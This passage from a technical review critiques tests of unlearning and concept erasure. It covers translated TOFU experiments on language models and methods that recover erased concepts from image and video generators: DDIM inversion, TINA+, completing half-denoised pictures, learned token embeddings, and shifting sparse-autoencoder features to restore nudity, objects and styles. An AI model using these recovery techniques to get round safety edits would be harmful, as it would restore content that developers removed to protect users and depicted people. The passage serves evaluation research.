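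The instruction adds no facts to the question, so these results are stronger evidence than those from a long optimised prefix. However, the choice of words depended on the original model, which could still produce the answer, and the researchers tried several selections of words per question. The biology questions were also multiple choice, and three independent guesses among four options include the right one 58 per cent of the time. Much of the 54.4 per cent could therefore be luck, and the study did not test a model never trained on the material to show how much. The news and book results are better evidence because those answers are harder to guess.

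### Other languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about TOFU's invented authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in one language, and asked about those two in all five languages. They repeated the unlearning with five different selections of authors.

After learning the facts in English, Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, scored 93 out of 100 on English questions. Unlearning them in English cut that score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German cut it by only 17, and in Chinese by 7. The transfer also depends on direction. For a model taught in Turkish, unlearning in English removed 55 of 99 points, though the model had previously scored only 11 on the English questions. A developer who unlearns in one language can't assume that the effect carries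 over to others.

A low score on a translated test after unlearning shows very little if the original model also scored low. Before any unlearning, the model taught facts in English scored only 10 to 15 on them in the other four languages. Much of the difficulty was in producing the answer rather than understanding the question. The same model scored 61 points higher on German questions when the prompt told it to reply in English. A multilingual test should therefore vary the language of both the question and the answer, and include the original model's score for each combination.

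### Absence or avoidance

The main argument for this definition is that it measures what users encounter, with little help from the tester. If the worry is that an image service will show sexual images to people who make ordinary requests, the right measure is how often it does so.

The main argument against this test is that it can't distinguish a model that lacks the content from one that avoids it. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed an unlearning method that repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains against any that leak. The resulting model's TOFU score with 128 answers was 0.04, which they describe as almost no leakage. The never-trained model scored 0.62 on the same test, so the residual score is negative. General damage is unlikely to explain this, because the unlearned model scored slightly above the never-trained one on the authors it was supposed to remember. It has most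 likely learned to avoid the right answers. Users may be better off with such a model, but its low score is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Xiang and colleagues tested for avoidance more directly. Using authors other than the forgotten ones, they measured how unlearning shifts a model's activations, then reversed that shift while the unlearned model was answering. This restored about half of the lost score in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma, Google's open model, while random shifts of the same size restored much less. They tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. But the reversal contained none of the forgotten facts. Before it was applied, the Qwen model that was taught and unlearned in English scored about 3 out of 100 on ordinary English questions.

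## Testing whether the model can reconstruct a supplied image

A model that no longer draws churches on request may have lost the ability, or it may only avoid drawing them when the word appears. Reconstruction tests try to bypass this avoidance by computing a seed from a picture of a church, a step called inversion, and starting the model from that seed. If the model then produces a church, researchers often conclude that it still has the concept. This conclusion assumes that a model without the concept would have failed, which the mathematics of inversion gives good reason to doubt.

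### From seed to picture and back

The deterministic version of the procedure is known as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), and it adds no fresh random noise along the way. Call the network's estimate of the noise in the array at step t ε̂(zₜ), leaving out the prompt and the step number, on which it also depends. The program can rearrange the mixing formula from training to estimate the clean picture:

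ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂(zₜ)) / √αₜ

It then mixes the same predicted noise back in, at a slightly lower level:

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂(zₜ)

Repeating these two operations down to step zero turns the seed into an encoded picture. To go the other way, put the first formula into the second and solve for zₜ:

zₜ = aₜ · zₜ₋₁ + bₜ · ε̂(zₜ)

where aₜ = √(αₜ / αₜ₋₁) and bₜ = √(1 − αₜ) − aₜ · √(1 − αₜ₋₁). The unknown zₜ appears on both sides, because the network needs it to predict the noise. The usual shortcut is to use the prediction for zₜ₋₁, which the program already has. Neighbouring arrays differ little, so each error is small, but the errors add up over the whole run. More careful methods keep adjusting zₜ until the two sides agree.

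Each step changes the array only slightly, so unless the network's prediction changes very abruptly, two different arrays can't become the same one, and the step has an exact inverse. With more and smaller steps, the procedure approaches a differential equation whose paths never merge. In that limit, every encoded picture has exactly one seed, whatever it shows. We therefore can't infer anything about what the network learned from the fact that a picture of a church has a seed.

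Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise. The inversion formula becomes zₜ = aₜ · zₜ₋₁, so inversion multiplies the picture by a series of numbers below one, and the seed is a faint copy of the church. Sampling reverses the multiplication and returns the church exactly. Given a random seed, the same network returns amplified static. It would produce a church only if the random numbers already formed one, which practically never happens.

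The older generator that Bau and colleagues tested was different, and left people and fences out of its reconstructions. That kind of generator starts from far fewer numbers than a picture contains, so most pictures have no seed that produces them, and a successful reconstruction is informative. A diffusion model's seed, by contrast, is as large as the encoded picture.

### Nine erasure methods and six concepts

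Rusanovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also measuring how likely the recovered seed is to come up at random. They tested nine erasure methods on churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a freshwater fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity, though not every method on every concept. They inverted each picture with the edited model, using the picture's caption as the prompt, and measured how closely the regenerated picture matched the original.

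For the second measurement they used the seed's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable seeds. The *relative distance* is how far the values for pictures of the erased concept lie from the values for random seeds, divided by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A relative distance of 1 means the erased concept's seeds are as close to random ones as those of ordinary photographs. A large value would mean the edit had pushed the concept to improbable seeds, and they illustrate good erasure with an invented case that scores 43. The highest value they report for a real model is 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, although the value is 2.43 in their detailed results.

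| Concept | Pixel accuracy, edited models | Pixel accuracy, original model | Relative distance, edited models | Relative distance, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 28.7–28.8 dB | 28.7 dB | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachutes | 32.3–32.5 dB | 32.5 dB | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.2–27.6 dB | 27.6 dB | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Tench | 31.4 dB | 31.4 dB | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

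The edited models reconstructed the pictures as well as the original model did, from seeds that were about as likely. A classifier recognised a church in 96 per cent of the reconstructions from each model, including the original. These results fit the researchers' conclusion that the models do not forget, but a test that can't detect forgetting would also give every model the same score.

Some details favour the second explanation. The pixel accuracy for churches varies by only 0.05 decibels across eight models that had been treated very differently. The limit is probably the encoder and decoder, which all the models share and which lose fine detail. Rusanovsky and colleagues found lower accuracy for brickwork and brushstrokes than for smooth surfaces. The original, unedited model has a relative distance of 0.52 on tench, so the low value seems to come from the pictures, although Rusanovsky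 and colleagues suggest that a value below 1 is a sign that an edit worked only through the text.

The relative distance seems to compare squared distances. In the paper's worked example, random seeds average about 23,200, the seeds of ordinary photographs 24,900 and those of the erased concept 25,900. The photographs' average is 1,700 above the random one and the concept's is 2,700 above it, a ratio of 1.6, but the example's relative distance is 2.49, which is roughly 1.6 squared. The most successful edit in the study therefore put the concept's seeds only about 1.6 times as far from the random average as those of other pictures.

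### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues then tested whether a picture has more than one seed. They started from an unrelated photograph, adjusted its encoded array until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and inverted the adjusted array to get a seed. By repeating this with different photographs, they found at least ten clearly different seeds for each of five pictures per concept, and a thousand for one picture of a garbage truck. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable, because a developer would have to deal with all these seeds.

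If the denoiser gives each encoded picture one seed, the extra seeds probably come from the decoder, which can turn many different arrays into nearly the same picture. Seeds for the same church differ by 0.62 or 0.63 on average in both the edited models and the original, which has the same decoder, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. If a never-trained model with the same decoder would also have many seeds, finding them is weak evidence about forgetting.

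A thousand seeds that reproduce the image may also be a negligible share of all possible seeds. Reconstruction can show that such seeds exist, but a user who picks a seed at random is likely to get one only if they are common.

### What a likely seed means

The strength of the study's conclusion depends on the claim that the recovered seeds are likely. The entries of a random seed are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the negative log-likelihood of a seed z is

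NLL(z) = (16,384 / 2) · ln(2π) + ½ · (z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₆₃₈₄²)

The first part is always 15,056. Each squared entry averages 1, so the second part averages 8,192, and a typical random seed scores about 23,248. The standard deviation of the score is the square root of 8,192, or about 90.

In the scrambled-church check, the seed for the intact church scored 23,050 and the seed for the scrambled one scored 23,890. The intact church's seed is about 2.2 standard deviations below the average, so it is slightly more probable than a typical random seed. The scrambled church's seed is about 7.1 standard deviations above the average. The researchers count this as evidence that their measure behaves sensibly.

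The score varies only with the sum of squares, which is the square of the seed's length. The church's seed has a length of about 126, the scrambled church's about 133 and a typical random seed's 128. These lengths don't show that either image's seed looks random in any other way. For example, a seed whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly 128 and scores exactly 23,248, although no random draw would look like that.

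The researchers' own demonstrations show the same limitation. The most probable seed is all zeros, and it produces a poor picture. They also made a picture from an extremely improbable seed, which scored about 80 million, and inverted it. Inversion returned a seed that scored about 24,000, though it reproduced the picture only roughly, at under 20 decibels. So a picture can get a reasonable score after inversion even if its original seed was far from the usual ones.

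Recovered seeds can also be much less likely than random ones. In one edited model, the scores of seeds for pictures of the erased concept averaged 24,400 and those for ordinary photographs 24,900, about 13 and 18 standard deviations above the average for random seeds. Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by using only relative scores. However, relative scores show only that pictures of the concept have seeds about as unusual as those of other supplied pictures, which is a weaker claim than that the model could easily come across pictures of the concept.

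A likely seed does not make a likely picture either. For an invertible map, the two are related by the change-of-variables formula:

NLL(picture) = NLL(seed) + ln |det J|

Here J is the matrix of the rates at which each number in the encoded picture changes with each number in the seed. Its determinant is the factor by which the map expands a small volume around the seed. Where the map expands more, it spreads the same probability over more pictures, so each one becomes less likely. The study leaves this term out, and it could easily matter. The log densities of the intact church's seed and the scrambled church's seed differ by 840, or 0.051 for each of the 16,384 dimensions. If the map stretched space about 5 per cent more per dimension around the intact church than around the scrambled one, the whole difference would cancel.

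The two quantities can be very different. For example, a model with a one-dimensional seed could map nearly all seeds to other buildings but stretch a tiny interval around zero to cover every possible church. Every church would then have a seed close to zero, the most probable value, but the model would almost never generate a church.

Even with the missing term, the formula would give the likelihood of one particular picture, but the concern is the chance of getting any church. That chance is the share of random seeds that lead to one. A seed that leads to a church can be as likely as any other seed even if very few seeds do, just as the winning ticket in a fair lottery is as likely to be drawn as every other ticket. To estimate the share, a tester has to draw random seeds and count the churches, which is the test of generation from scratch. The share of seeds is also a much more natural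 reading of the "reasonable likelihood" in Rusanovsky and colleagues' account of forgetting than the length of one recovered seed.

### A face from a network that has learned nothing

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) test reconstruction without any text. They had noticed that inversion works badly when the prompt names the concept, because the edited model steers away from the name. An empty prompt avoids this but makes the usual inversion shortcut less accurate. TINA therefore solves the exact inversion equation numerically at every step, then runs the edited model from the resulting seed, again with an empty prompt. The target pictures come from the original model, and a classifier decides whether the concept is present in the output.

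TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 44 to 80 per cent of cases after each of eight edits meant to remove it. The gap between TINA and attacks that search for a revealing prompt was widest for AdvUnlearn and STEREO, two methods that train the model to resist such prompts. After AdvUnlearn, the best-known prompt search recovered the style in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for TINA. After STEREO, it recovered the style in none, compared with 44 per cent for TINA. The researchers called successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

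Xiang and colleagues also found that the recovered seeds for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks showed little grouping by object, but the activations those seeds produced inside the edited models fell into clear groups. They take this to confirm that the knowledge is still there. But the seeds hold enough information to rebuild four visibly different kinds of picture, so the network has to turn that information into something picture-like at some point, and the groups may only reflect this. To rule that out, they would need to run the same analysis on a network without the knowledge.

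*TINA+*, an August paper by the same six authors (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports a control of that kind for the reconstructions themselves. They applied inversion to an untrained denoiser with random weights, using 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of the singer Taylor Swift. The table gives the share of reconstructions in which a classifier recognised the style or the face.

| Procedure on the random network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
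|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a different starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

A random network that had learned nothing returned a recognisable Taylor Swift 88 per cent of the time. All of the face must have come from the supplied picture and the decoder, which removes the basis for the claim of definitive proof. For Van Gogh's style, TINA averaged about 70 per cent over the eight edited models, only ten points above the random network. With 50 pictures per model, ten points is five pictures, a difference that could easily arise by chance in any single comparison.

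In the first paper, the researchers argued that the STEREO model's score of 44 per cent showed that a substantial part of the knowledge had survived, but the random network used as a control scored 60 per cent. The STEREO model kept the layout of the paintings but often lost the brushwork, so it reproduced style less well than a network that had never been trained on paintings. Although the edit clearly changed something, the 44 per cent score is not evidence that the model retains the style.

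### The length constraint

The researchers fixed the problem by looking at the arrays between the picture and the seed. When training adds noise to an encoded picture, the expected squared length of the array at step t is

αₜ · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − αₜ) · 16,384

where ‖z₀‖² is the squared length of the encoded picture. The first term fades as the picture does, and the second grows as noise replaces it. Because a full array of noise is longer than a typical encoded picture, the total should rise towards 16,384. With the original Stable Diffusion, inversion followed this curve reasonably well. With the random network, the length collapsed instead.

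The imaginary network that always predicts zero behaves the same way. Its inversion only shrinks the picture, so the squared length at step t is αₜ · ‖z₀‖², with no noise term. The random network's predictions need not be exactly zero, but the collapse suggests that it too mostly shrank the picture and then enlarged it again.

TINA+ adds a penalty when an array's squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value for its step. At the last step, this allows any seed longer than about 121, compared with a typical length of 128. Arrays that are too long receive no penalty. The length check is unreliable in the first few steps of inversion, so TINA+ replaces those steps by mixing a known amount of random noise into the picture.

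With this constraint, recovery from the random network fell to zero for both the style and the face. Recovery from edited models stayed high, averaging 66.8 per cent for Van Gogh's style and 89.5 per cent for churches across eight erasure methods. For Taylor Swift, it was 96 per cent after ESD and 94 per cent after STEREO. Two other celebrities were harder to recover after STEREO, at 46 and 64 per cent. The researchers also edited PixArt, an image model with a different architecture, to remove parachutes. The edited model drew none when asked, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

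TINA+ is clearly a better test than TINA, and this useful correction came within five months. The later paper also words its conclusion more carefully, as "stronger evidence" rather than proof. It is still unclear which kinds of model the constraint can distinguish.

### Untrained is not the same as never-trained on churches

The constraint shows whether a network has learned to remove noise. An untrained network can return the picture only by letting the array shrink. When the penalty prevents this, it conflicts with the inversion equation, and the picture breaks up. A working denoiser avoids this conflict because it has learned to predict noise of the right size.

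A model trained on millions of photographs, none of them showing a church, would also be a working denoiser. It would have seen stone, windows, sky and towers, and it would have learned how large the noise is at every step, whatever the picture shows. When it inverted a church, its arrays would most likely have about the right length. The constraint doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a church or anything else. It checks the length of an array, as the seed-likelihood measure does, but at almost every step and only against a lower limit. Even the seed of the scrambled church, with a length of 133, would therefore satisfy it at the last step.

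The zero on the random network is also limited evidence, because Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing how that network failed and then tested it on the same network. The result shows that the penalty does what they built it to do, but not how TINA+ behaves on a model that fails for another reason, such as having learned about everything except the concept.

A tester could settle the matter by running the same inversion on a model trained without pictures of churches. Neither the two TINA papers nor Rusanovsky and colleagues report such a control. Xiang and colleagues had a chance to run a similar check on PixArt. They had meant to test it on tench, but switched to parachutes after finding that even the unedited model couldn't draw one. Inverting pictures of tench with that model would have been an easy and informative check, though an imperfect one, because PixArt may have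 trained on pictures of the fish without learning its name. A high recovery rate would still have shown that reconstruction can succeed with an unedited model that can't draw the object on request.

A trained model reproduced the scrambled church only poorly, however, which suggests that reconstruction depends to some extent on whether a picture resembles what the model has learned. But an ordinary church looks much more like a town hall than like shuffled tiles, so a model never trained on churches would probably reconstruct them nearly as well as the original model does, with some loss in details that only churches have. Van Gogh's brushwork may be harder for a model trained without it, because fewer other pictures share it. These are guesses, but an experiment with a small diffusion model could test them with modest resources.

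### Seeds from another model

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, applied inversion to ten common objects, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 150 pictures of each. They compared the erasure methods ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which trains the model against adversarial prompts. In one version of the test, they computed each seed with the edited model. In the other, they computed it with the original model and then passed it to the edited one. The prompt was empty in both.

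| Share of outputs showing the object | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Seed from the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Seed from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

When the seeds came from the edited model, the three methods scored almost the same, and all came close to the 96.1 per cent that the original model achieved with ordinary text prompts. This again looks like a ceiling that the test imposes. Weng and colleagues nearly say so when they explain that the inverted seed "inherently preserves concept-related information". They treat this as a reason to include the test, since image-editing tools use inversion and users supply their own pictures. That is a fair reason to measure the behaviour, but the information in the seed makes the result weak evidence about what the model itself retains. They had no never-trained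 model for comparison either.

Seeds from the original model reveal more because they were not fitted to the edited one. If the edit has changed how the model removes noise from a picture of a ship, the old seed should no longer lead to the ship. UCE mainly changes how the prompt affects the picture, so with an empty prompt the model should behave almost as before. The old seeds worked 95.2 per cent of the time after UCE but only 57.3 per cent of the time after ESD, which suggests that ESD had altered the denoising itself. Inversion on the edited model did not show this difference because it found a new seed to suit the altered network.

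However, Weng and colleagues also computed seeds with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the version they had edited, 1.4. These seeds worked about 90 per cent of the time after both ESD and Receler, far more often than seeds from version 1.4 itself. Weng and colleagues suggest that the version 1.5 seeds fall outside the region where the edit suppresses the object. If so, a low score with the original model's seeds may reflect a fairly local change.

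The prompt also affects recovery, even when the seed contains the picture. With seeds from the edited model, replacing the empty prompt with the word "image" lowered recovery to between 71 and 77 per cent. With the object's name as the prompt, recovery was 57 per cent for ESD, 60 for Receler and 91 for UCE. A reconstruction score should therefore be reported with the prompt and the model that produced the seed.

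Weng and colleagues' proposed defence gives some idea of how much the seed contributes. Partway through the run, it finds the region of the array where the object is forming, overwrites it with random noise and lets the edited model continue. With seeds from the edited model and an empty prompt, recovery fell from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to about 54 for UCE. With most of the object gone from the array, the edited models often replaced it with something else or nothing. The cases in which the object came back are harder to interpret, because the noise may have missed part of it or the surroundings may have indicated what was missing. The researchers did not overwrite the same region in the original model, so we can't tell how often a model that can certainly generate a ship would have restored it.

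## Testing whether the model can complete a partial example

Overwriting part of the array, as Weng and colleagues did, makes a test more informative than full inversion because the edited model has to fill the gap itself. However, a model that completes half an image of a church may not be using anything it learned about churches, because the visible half may reveal what is missing.

Tests differ a lot in how much the model has to add. A tester can supply most of a picture, a faint trace of one in heavy noise, a made-up word tuned on a few examples, a fixed change to the activations, or only extra random noise.

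### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues used several of these tests to tell guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. The difference is easiest to see in how a diffusion model uses its prompt. At every step, the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

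The number w is fixed, often at 7.5. The first term favours pictures that are likely whatever the prompt, and the bracket favours pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes only the bracket, while destruction also changes the first term, which lowers what Lu and colleagues call the unconditional likelihood of a church. If an edit only avoids the concept, the concept should come back when something other than the prompt points to it. Destroying the concept should prevent this, but the model may also lose similar concepts.

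They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods to remove ten objects and three art styles. Besides UCE, STEREO, the two versions of ESD and the task-vector method, they tested gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, and RECE, which repeats a direct edit of the weights until it has dealt with the embeddings that bring the concept back. The table uses figures from the study's preprint and shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, except in the last column, which is for unrelated concepts.

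| Edit | Name only | Masked picture | First 10 steps supplied | First 5 steps supplied | Learned word | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 42.7 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 36.9 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
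| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

### Hiding part of the picture

In the masking test, the tester hides the centre of a picture and the model fills it in. Lu and colleagues reason that a model with no knowledge of the concept should be unable to fill the gap correctly. All seven edited models scored above 60 per cent, but this may overstate how widely erasure failed, because the classifier scored the whole image, including the part left visible. A church with a badly filled centre may still look like a church. The gradient-ascent model recovered almost nothing in any other test but scored 61.7 per cent here, so the visible part probably accounts for most of every model's score. Running the classifier on the same pictures with the gap left grey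 would show how much the visible part contributes.

They also scored the filled region alone with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. The original model scored 29.5 and the edited ones between 22.7 and 26.9. Images can score well above zero on this scale without showing the concept. When the edited models received only the concept's name, they mostly failed to draw it, but their images scored between 19.6 and 24.3. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 24.8 on the filled region and 24.3 when given only the name, which is hardly any recovery, although a score for part of an image isn't strictly comparable with one for a whole image.

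Even when the filled gap is scored fairly, the result depends on what the mask hides. The task-vector model restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, but the same brushwork runs through the whole painting, so the model could copy it from the visible part. A better test for the okapi would hide the legs and leave the brown body visible. A model that never trained on okapis would most likely draw a horse's legs, so white stripes would be good evidence that the edited model had retained information specific to okapis.

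### Finishing what the original model began

In another test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the picture. After 5 steps the array still looks like static. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the picture accounts for only about 2 per cent of the array's variance at that point, and 4 or 5 per cent after 10 steps. The standard formula for a noisy channel, ½ · log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits per number, gives a rough upper limit on the information the array can hold about the picture, about 200 bits after 5 steps and 540 after 10. That is more than the 80 bits in a five-token request but far less than the 131,072 bits that a computed seed can hold.

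Recovery after 5 steps is therefore much better evidence that a capability remains than a successful inversion is. With that little help, UCE went from 4.4 to 42.7 per cent, and ESD-x, RECE and ESD-u all passed 30 per cent. Those models had to generate nearly all the visible detail themselves. STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent stayed below 4 per cent.

The number of steps the original model runs determines how much of the picture the tester supplies. With no steps, the test is ordinary generation, and with all 50, the original model has drawn the whole picture, so every erased model passes. STEREO's score rose from 3.2 per cent at 5 steps to 21.2 per cent at 10, so whether it counts as removing a concept could depend on how many steps the tester chose. It would be better to report scores across the full range of steps.

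A model never trained on the concept would also finish some of these pictures correctly. If it finished 20 per cent correctly after 5 steps, UCE's residual score would be (42.7 − 20) / (78 − 20), or 39 per cent. If it finished 40 per cent correctly, the residual score would be only 7 per cent. The 20 per cent rate seems more likely, though this is a guess, because a trace of 200 bits would fit many things besides the concept.

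### What resistance costs

The three edits that best resisted the completion test also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. Their models drew them in 52 to 60 per cent of images, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for the other four. Some of their resistance may therefore come from the models being worse at drawing in general. This can't explain most of it, because the gradient-ascent model still drew unrelated concepts about half the time but completed the erased one in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Giving each edited model half-finished pictures of unrelated things would help separate general damage from erasure of the concept.

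Lu and colleagues also applied the edits at increasing strength and tracked what the models generated in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the original concept and often settled on one substitute. With the two versions of ESD, the substitutes varied more. Lu and colleagues take a consistent substitute as a sign of destruction, because the prompt still guides the model to a particular result but the concept is no longer available to it. As they acknowledge, avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, so this is weak evidence without the other tests.

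### Teaching the model a new word

A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Textual inversion* adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and looks for an embedding v that helps the model remove noise from a few example pictures:

minimise over v: the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, v)‖²

Here zₜ is a noisy example picture and ε is its noise. The model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. The same v has to work for every example, every pattern of noise and every step, so it tends to capture what the examples have in common. After tuning the word on pictures of a dog, a tester can ask for it "on a beach" and get a picture unlike any of the examples. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) used this technique to bring back erased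 concepts, and the technique has since become a common test.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a learned word restored the concept in 71.2 per cent of images after UCE, close to the original model's 78 per cent. UCE changes how existing words affect the picture, so it isn't surprising that a new word still works. After gradient ascent, the same procedure restored nothing. This supports the test, because it shows that a learned embedding cannot make every model draw the concept.

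Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found a less reassuring result. They trained a word on 25 pictures for each combination of concept and erasure method. After they used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier recognised the style in every test image, compared with only 62 per cent of the original model's images. Because the score was higher after the edit than before it, the test must be measuring something besides what survived the edit.

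### What frozen weights guarantee

In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) applied learned words to three open video generators. Because they kept the models' weights frozen, they argue that "any successful recovery must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters".

Xie and colleagues overlook how much information the embedding can hold. They trained five made-up tokens on 20 to 100 videos of each concept, which the original model had generated. The text encoder in CogVideoX, one of the generators, uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the five tokens hold 20,480 numbers, more than an entire seed in Stable Diffusion. Developers also use textual inversion to personalise models, for instance so that a user can generate pictures of her own dog. It is more plausible that the weights already held dogs in general and the embedding specified hers than that the weights already held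 her particular dog, as Xie and colleagues' reasoning implies.

Two of the three erasure methods tested don't change the weights. NegPrompt adds words for the model to steer away from, and SAFREE adjusts how the prompt influences the video during generation. With the smaller CogVideoX model, PROBE brought the nudity rate back to 56.16 per cent after each method, compared with 56.14 per cent before erasure. These results are a useful check that the test can detect a retained concept, but we already knew the concept was still there because the weights hadn't changed. T2VUnlearning is the more interesting case because it does change the weights.

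| Nudity rate | Original | After T2VUnlearning | With PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.14% | 19.63% | 28.90% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.08% | 11.12% | 12.40% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.28% | 18.64% | 31.28% |

The paper's supplement has the most helpful evidence about where the content came from. The 28.90 per cent figure came from tokens that started at the embedding of the concept's own word. When the tokens started from random numbers, the rate was 19.43 per cent, no higher than without PROBE. Both versions used the same videos and had the same number of values to adjust, so the tokens evidently don't carry nudity in from the videos on their own. Training seems to have modified the embedding of a word that the model still connected with the concept until the edit no longer blocked it. For this model, Xie and colleagues may well be right that something survived, even though frozen weights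 do not prove it. However, the search from random numbers may just have failed to find a good embedding.

Other details make the small recoveries hard to interpret. On CogVideoX-2B, the rate varied between 23.47 and 28.90 per cent as the number of example videos went from 10 to 200, and was lowest at 200. The rise of 1.28 points on CogVideoX-5B could easily be chance. A search limited to real words raised the rate on CogVideoX-2B by less than a point, to 20.45 per cent. This fits both explanations, because real words carry less information and are also harder to optimise.

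The results for objects are weaker still. After T2VUnlearning, PROBE raised average recognition of ten objects from 7.44 to 10.32 per cent, compared with 56.23 per cent for the original model. Human raters found the objects less recognisable with PROBE, scoring them 0.515 on average, compared with 0.695 without it. They also gave celebrity faces lower scores with PROBE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the well-known disagreement between automatic scores and human judgement, but it fits badly with their conclusion that every method left measurable capacity behind.

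### Adding a direction to the activations

A tester can also supply the concept while the picture is forming. In the final version of their study, Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the concept in partly denoised arrays. At each step, the program shifts the array in the direction that raises the classifier's score. This brought concepts back in models where other tests had not. But the classifier had learned from examples of the concept, and at every step it supplied a new correction based on the picture so far.

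SAE-Audit, the main test in Shi and colleagues' paper, limits the help to a fixed change in the activations. It relies on *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite a list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vector b is constant, and at most 32 of the coefficients z are above zero for any one input. Researchers call the directions *features*, and some of them correspond to recognisable things. Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on activations from the original model, then used them to describe both models with the same features.

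To find the features that an edit had affected, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same city sidewalk. They scored each feature by A · (1 − R). A measures how large and consistent the difference between cat and dog prompts was in the original model, and R is the share of that difference that survived the edit. High scores go to features that used to respond to cats and no longer do. They kept the top ten in each of three blocks of the network, took the original model's average cat-minus-dog difference on those features, and added it to the erased model's activations:

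h′ = h + α · d

Within each block, d is the same for every prompt, step and position in the picture. They chose the strength α on one set of scenes and tested it on another. As a control, they moved the same values onto randomly chosen features, so that the activations changed by a similar amount in an unrelated direction.

They tried this on thirteen concepts and six erasure methods. They excluded 11 of the 78 combinations because the erased model still drew the concept too often without any help. For the other 67, they counted the concept as recovered if the chosen direction beat the random control in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points. The table shows the results for the more successful of two rules for choosing the blocks.

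| Concepts | Combinations recovered | Average recovery rate | Average with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, bicycle, truck, fire hydrant | 20 of 23 | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 5% |
| Pikachu, Spider-Man, Stormtrooper, ASICS logo | 7 of 20 | 17% | 1% |
| Van Gogh, Monet, Seurat, Kirchner | 5 of 19 | 24% | 1% |

The random controls show that a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to bring the concept back. The high rates are less certain. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen some test images before settling the method. They later rebuilt the audit of the UCE edit meant to remove cats, and fixed every setting before generating new scenes. The direction produced cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random control and 21 for the original model. In the first experiment, which had filtered out unsuitable cases, the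 rate for the same edit was 76 per cent. In a small trial on FLUX, a newer image model, the concept appeared in 11 of 48 images with the chosen direction and in 8 with a random one.

The detectors also accepted some poor pictures. In several bicycle recoveries, repeated bicycle frames filled the image and replaced the person the prompt asked for. All five recovered styles were Seurat's, and the direction had mostly restored the pointillist dots. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's options, the Seurat rate after ESD-x fell from 94 to 19 per cent, while the original model's fell only from 88 to 75.

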